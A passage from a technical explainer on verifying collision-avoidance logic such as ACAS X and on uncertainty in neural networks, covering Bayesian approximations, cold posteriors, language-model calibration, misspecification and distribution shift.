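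Searches of 100 three-aircraft encounters produced 25 near mid-air collisions. One kind came from the coordination messages, which pass between pairs of aircraft. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were told to follow the same vertical rate, so they gained no separation. The developers already knew about this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

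Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. They kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each of 2,700 starting points, 27,000 in total. ACAS X alone failed in 28 paths from 10 starting points. When they reversed the search, TCAS alone failed in 39 paths from 22 starting points. In one encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely, but ACAS X issued an advisory that led to a near mid-air collision. Some of the other ACAS X failures occurred because it alerts later than TCAS, which is also one reason it produces fewer unnecessary alerts.

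The researchers chose dangerous starting positions and then searched for the worst outcomes, so the 18% and 25% do not estimate how often ACAS X fails. The simulations also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed and who responded five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after later ones. The search can miss failures, so finding none does not prove that an encounter is safe.

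### Proving that an advisory is safe

A mathematical proof can cover every case that satisfies its assumptions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out the positions and speeds for which an advisory is safe and checked the argument with theorem-proving software. The model is "hybrid" because it combines the aircraft's continuous motion with advisories that change at particular moments.

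For example, two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude when one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second. The pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 ft per second squared. To achieve a 100 ft separation, the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach the climb rate, gaining 39 ft, and another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 ft. The advisory is safe if at least 10.6 seconds remain before the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally, provided that the other aircraft stays level. If the pilot takes 8 seconds to respond, the minimum is 13.6 seconds.

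Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advisories of the ACAS X version then under development and found cases where the two conflicted. Each conflict is a counterexample to the claim that the advisories are always safe under the proof's assumptions. It isn't necessarily a mistake in the table, because ACAS X minimises an average cost and may allow a small risk in order to avoid many unnecessary alerts. But it gives the developers a specific case to examine, even if that case is rare in simulation.

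The longer version of the study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), also covers encounters in which a second advisory follows the first. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game between the two aircraft, in which the other pilot can change course. None of these proofs gives the probability that real pilots and sensors will satisfy their assumptions.

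### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the variant for large unmanned aircraft, also issues advisories to turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lookup table for these advisories needs seven variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each additional variable multiplies the size of the table. With ten values per variable, five variables give 100,000 states and seven give 10 million.

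Researchers have tried to save memory by training neural networks to approximate the table. A network receives the state variables and outputs a score for each advisory. Its memory use depends on the number of weights, not the number of states. But the network's advisory can differ from the table's, and testing cannot cover every possible combination of distances, angles and speeds.

Reluplex, an algorithm from a group that included Kochenderfer, can prove that a network satisfies a property for every input in a given range. Its name combines "ReLU", a common type of network unit, with "simplex", a standard method for solving linear inequalities. A ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise leaves the input unchanged. Once the units that output zero are known, the whole network reduces to linear equations.

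Take a network with one ReLU and one input x, the height of the other aircraft above this one in hundreds of feet. The network advises a climb if this score is positive:

score = max(0, x − 4) − 0.5x + 0.4

The property to prove is that the network never advises a climb when the other aircraft is x hundred feet above, for any x from 1 to 5. For x from 1 to 4, the ReLU outputs zero and the score is 0.4 − 0.5x, which is at most −0.1. For x from 4 to 5, the score is 0.5x − 3.6, which is at most −1.1. The score is always negative, so the property holds for every height in the range, including untested ones.

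With 100 ReLUs there could be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that would violate the property and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. It either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, though checking a difficult property may take too long.

Katz and colleagues describe the compressed ACAS X tables as one of the first applications of neural-network verification and say the work helped start the field. Their example of a property for the vertical logic is that the network should never advise a descent when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Researchers have since applied verification tools to networks in other safety-critical systems.

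A network proved to satisfy this property in every state might still issue a sequence of advisories that leads to a collision. To rule that out, a proof must also model how the aircraft move after each advisory. The basic mathematics also assumes exact numbers, but a flight computer rounds them, so a very small safety margin in the proof could disappear in the software.

### Standards and use in 2026

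RTCA, the US organisation that develops aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X as the next collision-avoidance standard in September 2018. The standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, is DO-385A. It includes the system's logic as computer code, and an FAA order, TSO-C219, specifies how manufacturers can build compliant equipment. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists separate variants for large unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu), small unmanned aircraft (ACAS sXu), and helicopters and urban air taxis (ACAS Xr).

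Before ACAS Xa was accepted, its developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. They then operated the system across the United States for nine months and found that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes.

Existing rules still require TCAS, and ACAS X has to work alongside it. Congress has considered new requirements since January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people. The airliner's TCAS was working but gave no manoeuvring instruction, because TCAS suppresses such instructions at low altitude. A House bill, the ALERT Act, would require collision avoidance systems on airplanes by the end of 2031, according to Reuters' *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026). An earlier version included provisions on ACAS Xa and Xr, according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back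 on House ALERT Act*. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that lawmakers have also agreed in principle to require equipment that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft, but Congress still has to approve the measure. This equipment can warn a crew about nearby traffic without ACAS X.

### What made acceptance possible

The table is fixed before takeoff. ACAS X estimates positions during flight, but it doesn't learn new table values or change its decision rule. Every manufacturer can install the same table, and engineers can test the exact version that will fly. They can later upload an improved table without rewriting the software.

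Engineers can also inspect the assumptions behind a decision. If ACAS X issues no advisory in an encounter, they can look up the penalties for that choice and for each advisory, and trace them to the assumed pilot delay or the penalty for alerting. The designers could explain the unexpected waiting period at similar altitudes this way. A neural network's weights don't have such direct meanings.

On airliners, the main variant of ACAS X advises the pilot, who flies the manoeuvre. The pilot remains in control, but the advice can still cause harm, because pilot procedures give it priority over a controller's instruction and the crew may have only 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

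ACAS X is also the last of several layers of protection, after the design of air routes and the work of controllers. A risk ratio of 0.048 means that about one near mid-air collision in 21 would still occur. That rate would be far too high for a flight-control computer, which aircraft depend on continuously, but it is acceptable for a system that acts only when the other layers have failed. Regulators could also compare ACAS X with TCAS, which already had a long service record. The evidence for ACAS X therefore does not show that a probabilistic controller can meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

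### Choosing the costs and modelling the traffic

The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between simulations and changes to the logic until the system gave an acceptable balance of safety and alerts. The penalties it assigns to alerts and collisions reflect that judgement and are not measurements of harm. Regulators, manufacturers and pilots' organisations can reasonably disagree about the balance. Katz and colleagues describe methods for inferring these groups' preferences by asking them to compare possible results, but the methods cannot determine whose preferences should count most.

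The encounter models are another source of doubt. An optimiser can exploit any mistake in the transition probabilities, and if the simulation contains the same mistake, the tests won't reveal it. Engineers found one such mistake, an omission, because they tested parallel approaches separately. For new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, there may be too little flight data to fit a model, so developers have to rely on experts' expectations. Even a good model can become outdated. TCAS began to produce too many unnecessary alerts partly because its designers had based it on the traffic of the 1990s. Developers and regulators therefore continue to collect the reports that collision avoidance systems broadcast whenever they issue an advisory, and use them to look for problems that the simulations missed.

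## How neural networks express uncertainty

Engineers wrote the probability models behind the Kalman filter and ACAS X. A neural network instead learns its task from examples by adjusting its weights, the thousands to billions of numbers that determine its output. Networks that classify images or produce text do output probabilities, but these are often too confident.

A **Bayesian neural network** has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so its predictions can reflect how well the training data determine those weights. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. They still disagree about how good the approximations are and how much the exact distribution would help.

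### Why a softmax score of 0.99 is not a 99% chance

Take an imaginary network that classifies camera images of a runway as "clear" or "obstructed". It computes a raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If the raw scores are 5.0 for "clear" and 0.4 for "obstructed", softmax gives "clear" a probability of 148.4 / (148.4 + 1.5) = 0.99.

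Training adjusts the weights to maximise the probability the network gives to the correct labels of the training images, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice, the training algorithm minimises the average of −log p(correct label), a penalty that is close to zero when this probability is near one. Designers usually add a second penalty for large weights. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that this second penalty can be read as a prior, in which case ordinary training searches for the single most probable set of weights.

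This procedure does not ensure that the network is right on 99% of the images it scores at 0.99. Suppose it already classifies every training image correctly, with raw scores that differ by 4.6 as above. Doubling all the raw scores raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 and cuts the penalty per image from 0.01 to 0.0001, without changing any of the network's decisions. Training therefore tends to inflate the scores, and only the penalty on large weights limits this.

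The inflated scores increase the penalty for errors on new images. If the network is right on 95% of the new images that it scores at 0.99, doubling the raw scores raises the average penalty on those images from 0.24 to 0.46. This increase does not show up during training, because the network makes no errors on the training images.

Engineers can reduce the problem by testing the network on images kept out of training. In this example, dividing every raw score by 1.56 turns the 0.99 into 0.95, which matches the observed frequency. The corrected score is right on average for images like those in the test, but it doesn't show whether an image is doubtful because of fog or because the training data included too few runways of that kind.

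### Averaging over many sets of weights

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data. Bayes' rule gives each set w a posterior probability p(w|D), and the predictive distribution for a new image x averages over all of them:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

The first factor in the integral is the network's prediction with weights w, and the second is the posterior probability of those weights. In practice, researchers draw a limited number of weight sets from the posterior, or from an approximation of it, and average the resulting predictions.

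The table shows invented predictions from five such networks for three images. Each number is the probability that the runway is clear.

| Image | Five predictions | Average | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, familiar runway | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| Thick fog | 0.52, 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.0002 |
| Unfamiliar runway markings | 0.98, 0.96, 0.50, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.073 | 0.177 |

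The last two columns come from splitting the variance of the outcome, counted as 1 if the runway is clear and 0 if it is not:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the prediction of network i and p̄ is the average prediction. The first term on the right, the uncertainty that remains within each network, estimates the aleatoric part. The second term, the disagreement between networks, estimates the epistemic part.

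The five networks' outputs average 0.50 for both the foggy image and the one with unfamiliar runway markings, so that number alone does not distinguish the two cases. For the foggy image, all five outputs are near 0.50 because the image does not settle the question. More training images would not help, but a radar might. For the unfamiliar markings, most of the outputs are far from 0.50, some high and some low, so labelled images of such runways would probably help.

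Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty can improve a warning system. *Uncertainty quantification for full-flight data based engine fault detection with neural networks* describes a fault detector tested on measurements from a commercially operated regional jet. The detector originally estimated only aleatoric uncertainty. When the researchers added a check for out-of-distribution inputs to account for epistemic uncertainty, it detected 2.8 times as many faults at settings that allowed few false alarms.

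Disagreement among the networks captures only part of the epistemic uncertainty. If all five were trained on the same mislabelled images, they may give the same wrong answer, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty will then be close to zero.

### Five approximations

A network with a million weights has a posterior in a million dimensions, so researchers cannot evaluate the integral over it directly. Their approximations differ in how much computation they need and which parts of the posterior they leave out.

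**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** (HMC) is the most accurate method and needs by far the most computation. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. If it runs for long enough, the accepted points are samples from the true posterior. Every step requires a pass through the whole training set, and a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes.

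Some samplers save computation by calculating each step from a small batch of the data, but the randomness of the batches can distort the result. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, measured this distortion on a ten-dimensional problem with a known answer. On a scale where zero is perfect, their basic sampler had an error of 0.003 when the noise was equal in all directions and 0.502 when it was correlated between dimensions. A correction reduced the second error to 0.055. A sampler that used all the data had an error of 0.0001.

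**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to fit the posterior. This takes about as much computation as ordinary training, with two numbers to store per weight instead of one. Treating the weights as independent ignores the relationships between them. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights to within a standard deviation of 0.1 but their difference only to within 2. Each weight is uncertain by about 1, but the best-fitting independent Gaussians have standard deviations of only about 0.1. For an image where the output depends on the difference, the approximation gives an uncertainty of 0.14 instead of 2.

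The **Laplace approximation** starts from a trained network, measures how sharply the posterior falls away around its weights, and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature. If the curvature for one weight is 25, that weight's standard deviation is 1/√25 = 0.2. The network does not need retraining, but a full description of the curvature for a million weights has a trillion entries, so engineers keep only part of it. The method also misses any other peaks in the posterior.

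**Monte Carlo dropout** uses dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Designers normally turn dropout off after training, but here they leave it on, run the same image through the network perhaps 50 times, and use the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. This needs no extra training, but the spread depends on a dropout rate that the designer chooses. If one unit adds 10 ft to a height estimate and dropout removes it half the time, that unit alone contributes a standard deviation of 5 ft, whether the network learned from a thousand images or a million. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that researchers have interpreted dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, and that critics found a related method, variational dropout, to rely on an improper prior, whose probabilities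 do not add up to one.

A **deep ensemble** averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network. Each member tends to settle near a different peak of the posterior, so the ensemble captures differences between peaks that variational inference and the Laplace approximation usually miss. It does not capture the uncertainty around each peak, and it weights all members equally, regardless of how probable their solutions are.

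### Cold posteriors

Using a batch-based sampler, Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. They tested it on two standard tasks, sorting small photographs into ten categories and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The results cast doubt on researchers' long-held assumption that predictions improve as these approximations come closer to the true posterior.

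It improved when they sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is a "temperature" below one:

p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T)

If one set of weights is four times as probable as another under the posterior, it has 80% of their combined probability. At a temperature of T = 1/5, the ratio becomes 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, and the share rises to 99.9%. This has the same effect as counting every training example five times and strengthening the prior to match. On the photographs, the sharpened posterior did much better at temperatures below 1/10, and it still outperformed a single network at T = 0.0001.

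Bayes' rule does not include such an adjustment. If the exact posterior predicts badly, approximating it more accurately may be a waste of effort. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that something must be wrong with the sampling, the prior or the likelihood. They also observed that, as of early 2020, no company had publicised deploying a Bayesian neural network.

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested the sampling explanation with full HMC in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They ran it on 512 of Google's specialised processors. The ten-category photographs alone took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

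With no sharpening, HMC was more accurate on the photographs than either a single network or a deep ensemble of 50, and it also beat the ensemble on the film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues traced the cold-posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, such as mirror images. Augmentation gives the network more evidence than the likelihood accounts for, so sharpening the posterior may partly compensate. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared.

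Even this study could not confirm that its samples covered the whole posterior. Separate runs largely agreed in their predictions, but for some weights they had clearly not explored the same regions. HMC also did worse on corrupted test images than every tested method that needed less computation.

Other researchers found further causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect using curation, data augmentation or the prior alone. Curation means selecting the training examples, for instance by keeping only images whose labels people agree on. The labels then contain less noise than the likelihood assumes. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), the effect always indicates underfitting, which means the unsharpened posterior fits the data too loosely.

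The question remains open. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that networks that learned simple video games by trial and error performed better at lower temperatures. These networks begin with little data and their actions determine what data they collect, so uncertainty affects what they learn. In 2026, *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* still treated the effect as a reason to question both priors and inference methods.

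Running HMC at the scale used in 2021 has not become practical either. Sommer and colleagues describe sampling with the full data set as impractical for large problems. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports a sampler up to ten times faster than a leading form of HMC, but says that sampling is still generally considerably slower than non-Bayesian methods, even for small networks.

The choice of temperature matters for safety because sharpening the posterior reduces the stated uncertainty. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers who want accurate predictions prefer different temperatures from those who want a posterior that remains useful under misspecification. A designer who tunes the temperature for average accuracy may therefore get uncertainty estimates that are unsuitable for deciding when a backup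 should take over.

### Are language models Bayesian?

A language model also ends in a softmax, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities describe how the text is likely to continue. For example, after "the runway is", a model might give "clear" a probability of 0.6 and "open" and "unobstructed" 0.2 each. All three continuations make roughly the same claim, so 0.6 is not the model's probability that the runway is clear.

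A more ambitious claim concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) sets out the argument that this is implicit Bayesian inference. In this view, the model's predictions approximate

p(y|x,C) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|C) dθ

where C is the set of examples in the prompt and θ is the hidden task that produced them. The formula matches the one for a Bayesian neural network, except that the uncertainty concerns the task and the weights stay fixed.

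The claim is testable because exact Bayesian predictions follow strict rules. Suppose a prompt contains the results of four independent trials, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and every success rate was equally likely beforehand. The Bayesian probability of a 1 on the next trial is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3. The order of the results does not affect this probability, a property called exchangeability.

The model can also generate the fifth result itself and then predict the sixth. With probability 2/3 it generates a 1, and its next prediction should be 5/7. With probability 1/3 it generates a 0, and its next prediction should be 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as its prediction for the fifth result. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If the average drifts from 2/3 to 3/4, the model has changed its estimate based on data it made up.

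Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the martingale property on artificial data. The property held when the models generated short sequences, but predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck et al. concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also argued that, without the martingale property, there is no principled way to divide a model's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, so a user could not tell whether more examples would help.

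In their reply, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the order of examples affects the predictions and measure how much. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 examples of simple random sequences and compared the models' predictions with the exact Bayesian ones. On average, the models' penalty exceeded the Bayesian penalty by between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction, where the penalty for predicting a fair coin toss is one bit. On a harder task, predicting numbers that depended on two inputs, the smaller model's excess was still 0.318 bits after 100 examples.

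Exact Bayesian inference therefore describes these models poorly, but their predictions can come close to it on simple tasks. But a small average excess loss is weak evidence that a model is fit for safety-critical use. A model that predicted perfectly 999 times and then gave the actual outcome a probability a million times too low would have an average excess loss of only 0.02 bits. Chlon and colleagues' test on simple sequences could not have shown such a large single error, because they mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' probabilities, which limits the penalty for any one prediction.

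Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can perform Bayesian inference when researchers train them specifically for it. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce posterior samples for common statistical models. The samples were similar in quality to those from standard methods. However, a general-purpose model trained to continue text has not necessarily learned to perform Bayesian inference.

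### How well calibrated are current models?

Most users never see token probabilities, so researchers often ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 this way on six sets of questions. The average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were correct.

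The gap between the models' stated confidence and their true chance of being right depended on the difficulty of the question. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, given the person's sex and current age, they stated 34% confidence on average and had about a 10% chance of being right. They tended to be underconfident on easy questions. Across all the age questions, models trained to reason step by step were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, against a true average of 54.2%, while the chat models' averaged 66.5%, against 52.8%.

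Some newer models do well on *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were about details a model could not know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875.

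Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of the one human tested. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. A model with the same accuracy that stated 82.7% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.143.

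Good results on short questions may not carry over to long tasks. In August 2026, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine, or 10.3%. Part of the gap may come from choosing problems by the model's own estimates, which favours those it overestimates.

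The stated probabilities still helped to rank the problems. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A ranking like this can be enough to decide when to hand a task to a person or a backup, if engineers set the threshold from measured failure rates and the tasks stay similar. But stated confidence does not always give a useful ranking. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher when it was wrong.

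The same study cites one explanation for overconfidence. Maximum-likelihood training tends to keep a model's confidence calibrated, but later training to optimise a reward, such as a score for answers people prefer, tends to inflate it. Developers use reward training to make models more helpful and capable, so they cannot simply leave it out.

### The case for Bayesian deep learning

Papamarkou and colleagues titled their 2024 position paper *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. Supporters of this view point out that training data rarely single out one set of weights. They argue that choosing one anyway discards information about the alternatives, which a system needs to recognise that it lacks data.

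Wenzel and colleagues list three reasons to expect Bayesian averaging to improve predictions, although their own experiments found the opposite. First, for some models simple enough to analyse, mathematicians have proved that the Bayesian average can beat common single estimates, even when the model is misspecified. Second, averaged predictions have been more robust in classical statistics. Third, deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, predict well. Izmailov and colleagues add that Bayesian methods can help a system choose which data to collect next, continue learning, and make decisions under uncertainty.

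Priors are a weak point of Bayesian neural networks. The designers of a navigation filter can estimate the strength of gusts, but nobody knows what value a particular weight in a network should have. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that this rules out informative priors on weights. Proponents reply that the choice of prior matters less than it seems. When Izmailov and colleagues tried three families of priors on the film reviews, accuracy ranged only from 86.3% to 86.9%. They suggest that a network's structure affects which functions it can easily learn more than the prior on its weights does. But similar accuracy does not show that any of these priors gives the right uncertainty where data are scarce.

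The two sides also disagree about deep ensembles. Their inventors built them without a prior or a posterior, so a sceptic can regard their success as evidence that Bayesian theory is unnecessary. Proponents count them as approximate Bayesian averages, and Izmailov and colleagues found that their predictions were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard variational inference were. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports that ensembles provided most of the available improvement for a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They required no more computation to run than the Bayesian samplers in the comparison and did not need their temperature adjusted.

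Aircraft designers can use Bayesian networks without putting one in control of an aircraft. *Case study training material* (2024), which a contractor wrote for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes a network that predicts the loads on an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. The document does not state the agency's position. Engineers train the network on many fast, approximate simulations and refine it with a few accurate ones. Where its epistemic uncertainty is high, they have a reason to run another simulation or a flight test.

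The same document warns that a Bayesian neural network is non-deterministic because each prediction uses random draws of the weights. The same input can therefore produce different outputs on different runs, unlike with a fixed table such as the one in ACAS X. Engineers can avoid this by storing one set of draws and reusing it for every prediction, as a deep ensemble does with its trained members.

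## When a Bayesian model is confident and wrong

An engineer can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still get a confident wrong answer if every hypothesis in the model is false, or if conditions in use differ from those in the training data. Researchers have proposed several repairs, but each addresses only one kind of failure.

### Misspecification

A hypothetical helicopter hovers just above the edge of a flat roof 10 m high. Its altimeter takes 100 readings, of which 50 are echoes from the roof, near 0 m, and 50 are echoes from the ground, near 10 m. The designers' model treats all the readings as coming from one Gaussian with an unknown mean and a variance of 1 m². Its flat prior makes every mean equally likely beforehand.

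With a flat prior, the posterior is centred on the average of the readings, 5 m, and its standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1 m. The model therefore gives a 95% probability that the height is between 4.8 m and 5.2 m, although no reading is near that range. After 10,000 readings, the estimate would still be 5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.01 m.

The arithmetic is correct. A mean of 5 m is off by 5 m for every reading, and a mean of 0 m is off by 10 m for half of them. Because a Gaussian likelihood falls exponentially with the squared error, the data are about 10⁵⁴³ times as probable under a mean of 5 m as under a mean of 0 m. A model with two reflecting surfaces would fit far better, but the designers didn't include one.

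Statisticians measure how far a model's distribution p is from the true distribution g with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(g ‖ p) = average over the true data of [log g(y) − log p(y)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions match and large when the model gives a low probability to things that often happen. As data accumulate, the posterior normally concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, however large that divergence is. If the second group of readings were near 1,000 m instead of 10 m, the posterior would be centred on 500 m and its standard deviation would still be 0.1 m.

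Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data generally don't reduce the effect of misspecification, although they do reduce the influence of a badly chosen prior. The width of the posterior is also wrong. If each echo is equally likely to come from the roof or the ground, the average of 100 readings varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, five times the model's figure. The model's 95% intervals would contain even the long-run average only about 30% of the time.

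The same limit applies to neural networks. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) split a network's error rate into three parts. Estimation error arises because training didn't find the best weights, approximation error because even the best weights for that network design make mistakes, and Bayes error because the task is ambiguous. A posterior over the weights describes doubt about which weights are best, so it may be narrow even if no set of weights can do the task.

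Sometimes the posterior doesn't even settle on the closest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they picked an input at random between −1 and 1 and made the output zero-mean Gaussian noise. On tails, they set both the input and the output to exactly zero. The best prediction is zero for every input.

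In one version, they fitted polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, all with the false assumption that the noise is the same at all inputs. Of these candidates, the flat line at zero was closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence and gave the best predictions. Yet as the data increased, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves, which predicted badly. A mixture of such curves can pass close to the data points that are exactly zero and spread out elsewhere, which imitates noise that varies with the input. The mixture therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, even though its average prediction is worse.

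When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the noiseless points, ordinary Bayesian inference worked well. The known theorems about convergence to the closest hypothesis rely on technical conditions that fairly simple problems can violate, as this example shows. Grünwald and van Ommen do not establish how often real data cause the same trouble.

### Tempered and robust posteriors

One repair reduces the weight of the data. A **tempered posterior** raises the likelihood to a power w below one:

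posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ

For the altimeter, w = 0.04 leaves the estimate at 5 m but increases the standard deviation from 0.1 m to 0.5 m, which matches the real variation between batches. This widening is the opposite of the sharpening that improved image classifiers.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose the power with a method called SafeBayes, which tests how well the posterior predicts each data point from the points before it. On 100 points from the polynomial example it chose about 0.4, and the resulting curve predicted very well. Putting a prior on the power and applying Bayes' rule to it did not reduce the overfitting nearly enough. Jewson points out that a single power generally can't correct the width for every unknown in a model.

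A **robust posterior** limits the influence of readings that fit badly. If 99 readings are near 10 m and one is 1,000 m, a Gaussian model's estimate is 19.9 m, because the penalty for missing a reading grows with the square of the distance. Designers can keep the estimate near 10 m by replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution, or by replacing the likelihood with exp(−loss), where the loss levels off for distant readings. Doubling the loss narrows the posterior without changing the best estimate, so designers must also find the right scale for the loss.

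Robustness to a few stray readings can be dangerous when the apparent strays are real. Suppose 55 echoes come from the ground and 45 from the roof just below the helicopter. A loss that levels off at three standard deviations discounts the 45 roof readings, so the posterior puts almost all its probability on 10 m of clearance. A model with two surfaces would be better, but someone has to think of it, and Jewson warns that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

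### Distribution shift

A model that fits its training data well can still fail when conditions change. Suppose a runway classifier is wrong on 0.1% of clear images and 10% of foggy ones. If 1% of images are foggy, its error rate is 0.2%. At an airport where 20% are foggy, its error rate is 2.1%. This is **covariate shift**, a kind of distribution shift in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct output does not.

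In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether uncertainty estimates stay calibrated when data shift away from the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. They also tested text, advertising records and DNA sequences. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew.

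The table gives calibration errors, in percentage points, for two sets of distorted photographs. A network that assigns 90% confidence to its answers and is right 80% of the time has an error of 10. The "worst quarter" columns give the error that a quarter of the distorted sets reached or exceeded.

| Method | Ten categories, median | Ten categories, worst quarter | 1,000 categories, median | 1,000 categories, worst quarter |
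|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

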